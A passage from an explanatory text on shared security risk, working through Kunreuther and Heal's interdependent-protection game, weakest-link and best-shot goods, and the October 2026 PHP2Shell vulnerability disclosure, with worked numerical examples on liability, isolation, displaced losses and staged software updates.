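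They propose testing release rules against many possible storms, as the Port of Los Angeles study tested its terminal against many possible sea levels, and letting operators depart from the manual only as far as the accuracy of the forecasts justifies. They acknowledge that nobody has yet applied such methods to decisions that operators have to make in hours or days.

Changing how a dam is operated is usually cheaper than rebuilding it. But the change works only as well as the forecast, while a taller dam would hold more water in any storm.

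### Neighbours who do not protect themselves

In 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. According to the court that convicted one of the bombers, the suitcase began in Malta on another airline and changed planes twice. Pan Am could inspect the bags it checked in, but it also relied on other airlines' inspections. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses this case to introduce a game.

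Suppose two firms each face a 10 per cent chance of a direct loss of 100. Protection costs 8 and removes this risk. An unprotected firm also has a 40 per cent chance of passing on a loss of 100 to its neighbour, whether or not the neighbour is protected. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

If both firms protect themselves, each pays 8. If neither does, each has a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 directly, an expected loss of 10. In the other 90 per cent of cases, it has a 40 per cent chance of losing 100 through its neighbour, which adds 0.9 × 40 = 36, for a total of 46. A firm that protects itself alone pays 8 and still expects to lose 40 through its neighbour, a total of 48.

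| One firm's choice | Neighbour protects itself | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 8 | 48 |
| Do not protect | 10 | 46 |

Each firm does best to copy the other, so it is stable for both to buy protection and for neither to. Two unprotected firms will stay at an expected cost of 46 each, although each could be paying 8, because neither gains by buying protection alone. Protection is worth 10 to a firm whose neighbour is safe but only 6 to a firm whose neighbour is not, because 40 per cent of the time the neighbour would have ruined it anyway. Both firms would therefore buy protection at a price below 6, and neither would at a price above 10. Between those prices, a firm buys it only if it is confident enough that the other will. At a price of 8, it must think the chance is more than one half.

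A small subsidy can therefore lead both firms to protect themselves. If a government pays one firm slightly more than 2 to do so, the other will follow without payment, and the first will then want to stay protected.

The same holds in larger groups. Suppose there are ten firms, each unprotected firm passes on a loss to each of the others with probability 5 per cent, and the other numbers are unchanged. Protection is worth 10 × 0.95ᵏ to a firm with k unprotected neighbours. With nine, it is worth 6.3, so no firm buys it. If a rule compels five firms to protect themselves, each of the remaining five has only four unprotected neighbours, so protection is worth 8.1 to them and they buy it voluntarily. Compelling only four firms would leave the value at 7.7, just too low for the others to buy it.

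Real firms may be harder to persuade than the model suggests. Kunreuther and colleagues (2009) compared laboratory games in which a partner's choice caused a definite loss with games in which it only made a loss more likely. Players cooperated much less when losses were uncertain, partly because they reacted to whether they had suffered a loss as well as to what their partner had done. Those games rewarded selfish play more than the game above, so the result applies only roughly here.

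The model also assumes that protection does not reduce losses that come from a neighbour. A vaccine, by contrast, protects against infection from any source. Protection of that kind is worth less when others have it, so people are tempted to rely on their neighbours instead of protecting themselves. Publicising how many others have protected themselves encourages firms like Kunreuther and Heal's to do the same, but it may discourage people from getting a vaccine, so an authority that wants more protection should find out which case it faces.

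### Weakest links and best shots

In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low, circular island where each resident owns a slice of land and builds the dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so that dike determines how safe everyone is. He contrasted this with a ring of anti-missile batteries that all fire at one incoming missile, where a single hit saves the whole country.

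Adding residents who must each maintain part of a dike ring lowers the chance that the ring holds, whereas adding laboratories raises the chance of finding a cure. If 20 residents each have a 95 per cent chance of maintaining their dike properly, the chance that the whole ring holds is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If 20 laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a cure, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent.

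Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) analyses the incentives in both cases. On the island, the resident who gains least from a dike relative to its cost sets the level of safety for everyone. If that resident owns an empty field, neighbours with houses may do better to pay for the field's dike than to raise their own. A group that depends on its weakest member should therefore spend its money on that member. With the batteries, the owner who gains most relative to the cost does all the work and the others contribute nothing, so the group should pool its money behind its most capable member.

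### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. They were in the language itself, so most website owners could not repair them and had to wait for the fixes.

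PHP's maintainers had known about one of the two flaws since an outside audit found it in 2024, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. At the time, nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. The possible repairs risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash servers, or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree which harm to accept, so the work stalled. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported both flaws after a review with AI tools, and the repair became the team's top priority.

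The maintainers planned to publish the repair on Thursday 22 October and sent it in advance to large hosting companies and software distributors, who agreed to keep it secret until then. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) recounts how the secret got out on 20 October through an anonymous post, screenshots and a video that Calif had published by mistake. The maintainers moved the release forward a day, but Chainguard, a distributor, published software containing the repair before the maintainers were ready. Attackers could then study the repair while other users were still waiting for it.

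Telling more organisations in advance protects more websites on the day of release but makes an early leak more likely, because any one of them could reveal the secret. To illustrate, suppose 50 organisations each have a 98 per cent chance of keeping it, independently of one another. The chance that all of them do is about 36 per cent.

Many owners took their websites offline or limited access while they installed the fix. Greig reports that companies and governments took down hundreds of sites. Dowling's *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (2026) reports that Britain's government took down 32 services, mostly as a precaution. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, warned of disruption and finished its emergency work about ten hours after the release, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

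InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the repaired version and how to confirm that it was installed. Owners need to know that a component is there before they can repair, isolate or switch it off. A list of components takes little work to keep and would have saved those operators time while the flaws were under attack.

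The mass break-ins many people feared did not happen. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes this to the repair being distributed in advance and the flaws being hard to exploit. Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release.

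Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security profession overreacted. The answer depends on what owners could know on the day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten hours offline would cost a company $100,000 and a break-in would cost it $5 million. Going offline is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 2 per cent. With working attacks apparently in circulation and no repair available, 2 per cent was a plausible estimate. The small number of break-ins is weak evidence that the danger was low, since going offline may have prevented some.

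The danger remained in November because the maintainers had repaired only PHP 8.2 and later. Greig cites a survey that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 reported versions too old to receive a repair. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be repaired.

### Working around someone else's component

An owner who cannot repair a component can put a barrier in front of it. While waiting for the repair, some website owners turned off a setting that tracks the progress of uploads, and others blocked the type of request that browsers use to send files. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects this advice, along with PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard's reply that only upgrading would work. Daubois, of the PHP security team, adds that the rumours got most of the details wrong and never mentioned the stopgap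 that did help. Such a barrier is quick to put up, but it depends on knowing how the attack works, and blocking uploads also stops legitimate users from sending files.

Barriers between neighbours are more dependable because they do not require that knowledge. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, suppose a barrier cuts the chance that a neighbour's loss reaches a firm from 40 to 4 per cent. If the neighbour stays unprotected, the barrier lowers the firm's expected cost with protection from 48 to 12, before the price of the barrier. With the barrier but without protection, the firm's expected cost is 13.6, so protecting itself is now the better choice whatever the neighbour does.

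An organisation can apply the same idea internally by isolating old parts of its system. A company that cannot upgrade an old program can take it off the public internet and let only a few employees reach it. This makes the program less useful, and a forgotten connection may still expose it. But isolation is often the only option for the hundreds of thousands of systems whose version of PHP no longer receives fixes.

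Isolation also makes gradual replacement safer. Suppose a company has ten old servers, each with a 10 per cent yearly chance of a break-in, and an intruder in one can reach the others. The chance that the company loses everything in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Replacing five servers with perfectly secure ones reduces this only to 41 per cent, and replacing the other five reduces it to zero. A company that runs out of money halfway has therefore paid half the cost for little more than a third of the benefit. If it isolates the servers from each other first, each replacement removes a tenth of the remaining expected loss, so stopping halfway still gives half the benefit.

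Rules and liability influence the owners instead of redesigning the system. Rules suit cases where inspectors can see whether people comply, as with brick buildings. Liability makes a firm pay for the losses it passes on. In the two-firm game, an unprotected firm would owe its neighbour 36 to 40 on average, far more than the 8 that protection costs, so both firms would protect themselves. Liability works only if someone can prove where a loss came from, which is difficult after a computer attack, and if the firm at fault can pay. Varian pointed out that an owner who expects full compensation has less reason to be careful, so a court may need to check that the victim took reasonable care too.

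Liability is a poor fit for the maintainers of free software, because they earn little from it and might stop maintaining it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 puts most of the responsibility on companies that sell products containing such software, and only light duties on non-profit organisations that support it. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which employs some of the maintainers, wants the companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security. Whittaker notes that reports of flaws are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

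Repairing PHP is like Hirshleifer's example of anti-missile batteries, because one good repair serves everybody. Suppose a larger team would cost $5 million a year and save each of 100,000 companies $200. Together the companies would gain $20 million, but none would pay for the team alone. In practice, a few of the largest users might gain enough to pay for it. Otherwise, the companies need an agreement or a levy.

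The remaining option is to respond quickly. An owner who controls nothing else can usually still decide when to shut down, whom to call and how soon to install a repair, so response capacity is most valuable to the owners with the least control. But owners cannot install a repair that does not exist, and the PHP maintainers had to package theirs before anyone else could act.

### When partial hardening moves the loss

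Strengthening one part of a system helps only if the harm does not simply go elsewhere. Let a be the loss that hardening prevents in the protected part each time it stops an event, m the share of those events that move to another part, and b the loss they cause there. The net saving per event is

a − m × b

If a new lock stops burglars who would each have taken $10,000 from a shop, and half of them go next door and take $6,000 each, the lock saves the street an average of $7,000 per burglar stopped. If all of them go next door and take $10,000 each, it saves the street nothing, although the shop's owner benefits just as much.

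Strengthening one building does not shift earthquake risk to another, so m is zero and each building can be judged separately. Attackers do move to other targets, sometimes more valuable ones, as in Bier's model. Floodwater moves too. When one town on a river raises its levee, the water that no longer spills there raises the river for towns on the opposite bank. The levee is still worth its cost if it diverts water from houses to fields. In May 2011 the US Army Corps of Engineers deliberately diverted water this way by blowing open a levee at Birds Point, Missouri. This flooded about 130,000 acres, mostly farmland, to protect Cairo, Illinois, and other towns along the river. The farmers bore the losses, and a fair scheme would compensate them from what the towns gained.

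Partial hardening can also achieve nothing, even when it doesn't shift harm elsewhere. On Hirshleifer's island, for example, a resident gains no protection by raising a dike that is already higher than the neighbour's, because the sea still comes in over the lowest section. Such work helps only if the owners can finish the whole ring or start with the lowest section.

### Faults that redesign brings

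A change can introduce new faults, and the US rule on reactors requires the NRC to consider how a change would affect a plant's complexity. The PHP team delayed in 2024 partly because of the same concern. Waiting proved a mistake, but the concern was reasonable, because a bad repair to PHP could have broken a large part of the web in a day.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for its protective software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost service. No attacker was involved. A company can reduce this danger by trying an update on a few machines first, but the rest then stay exposed for longer to the attacks the update is meant to stop.

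Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 servers, an update has a 1 per cent chance of crashing every server that receives it, and each crash costs $1,000. Updating all the servers at once would cost an average of $100,000 in crashes. Trying the update on 100 servers for four hours first reduces this to $1,000, if the trial reveals the fault. The delay is worthwhile if the four extra hours of exposure to attack cost less than $99,000 on average, or about $25,000 an hour. If a successful attack would cost $10 million, the chance of one must therefore be below about 0.25 per cent an hour. An owner may well accept the delay for an ordinary flaw, but not for one that attackers are already using.

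The PHP maintainers made this distinction a few days after the emergency. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, the third flaw can be exploited only with a very unlikely combination of settings. The maintainers left the fix for a routine release, which gave them more time to test it.
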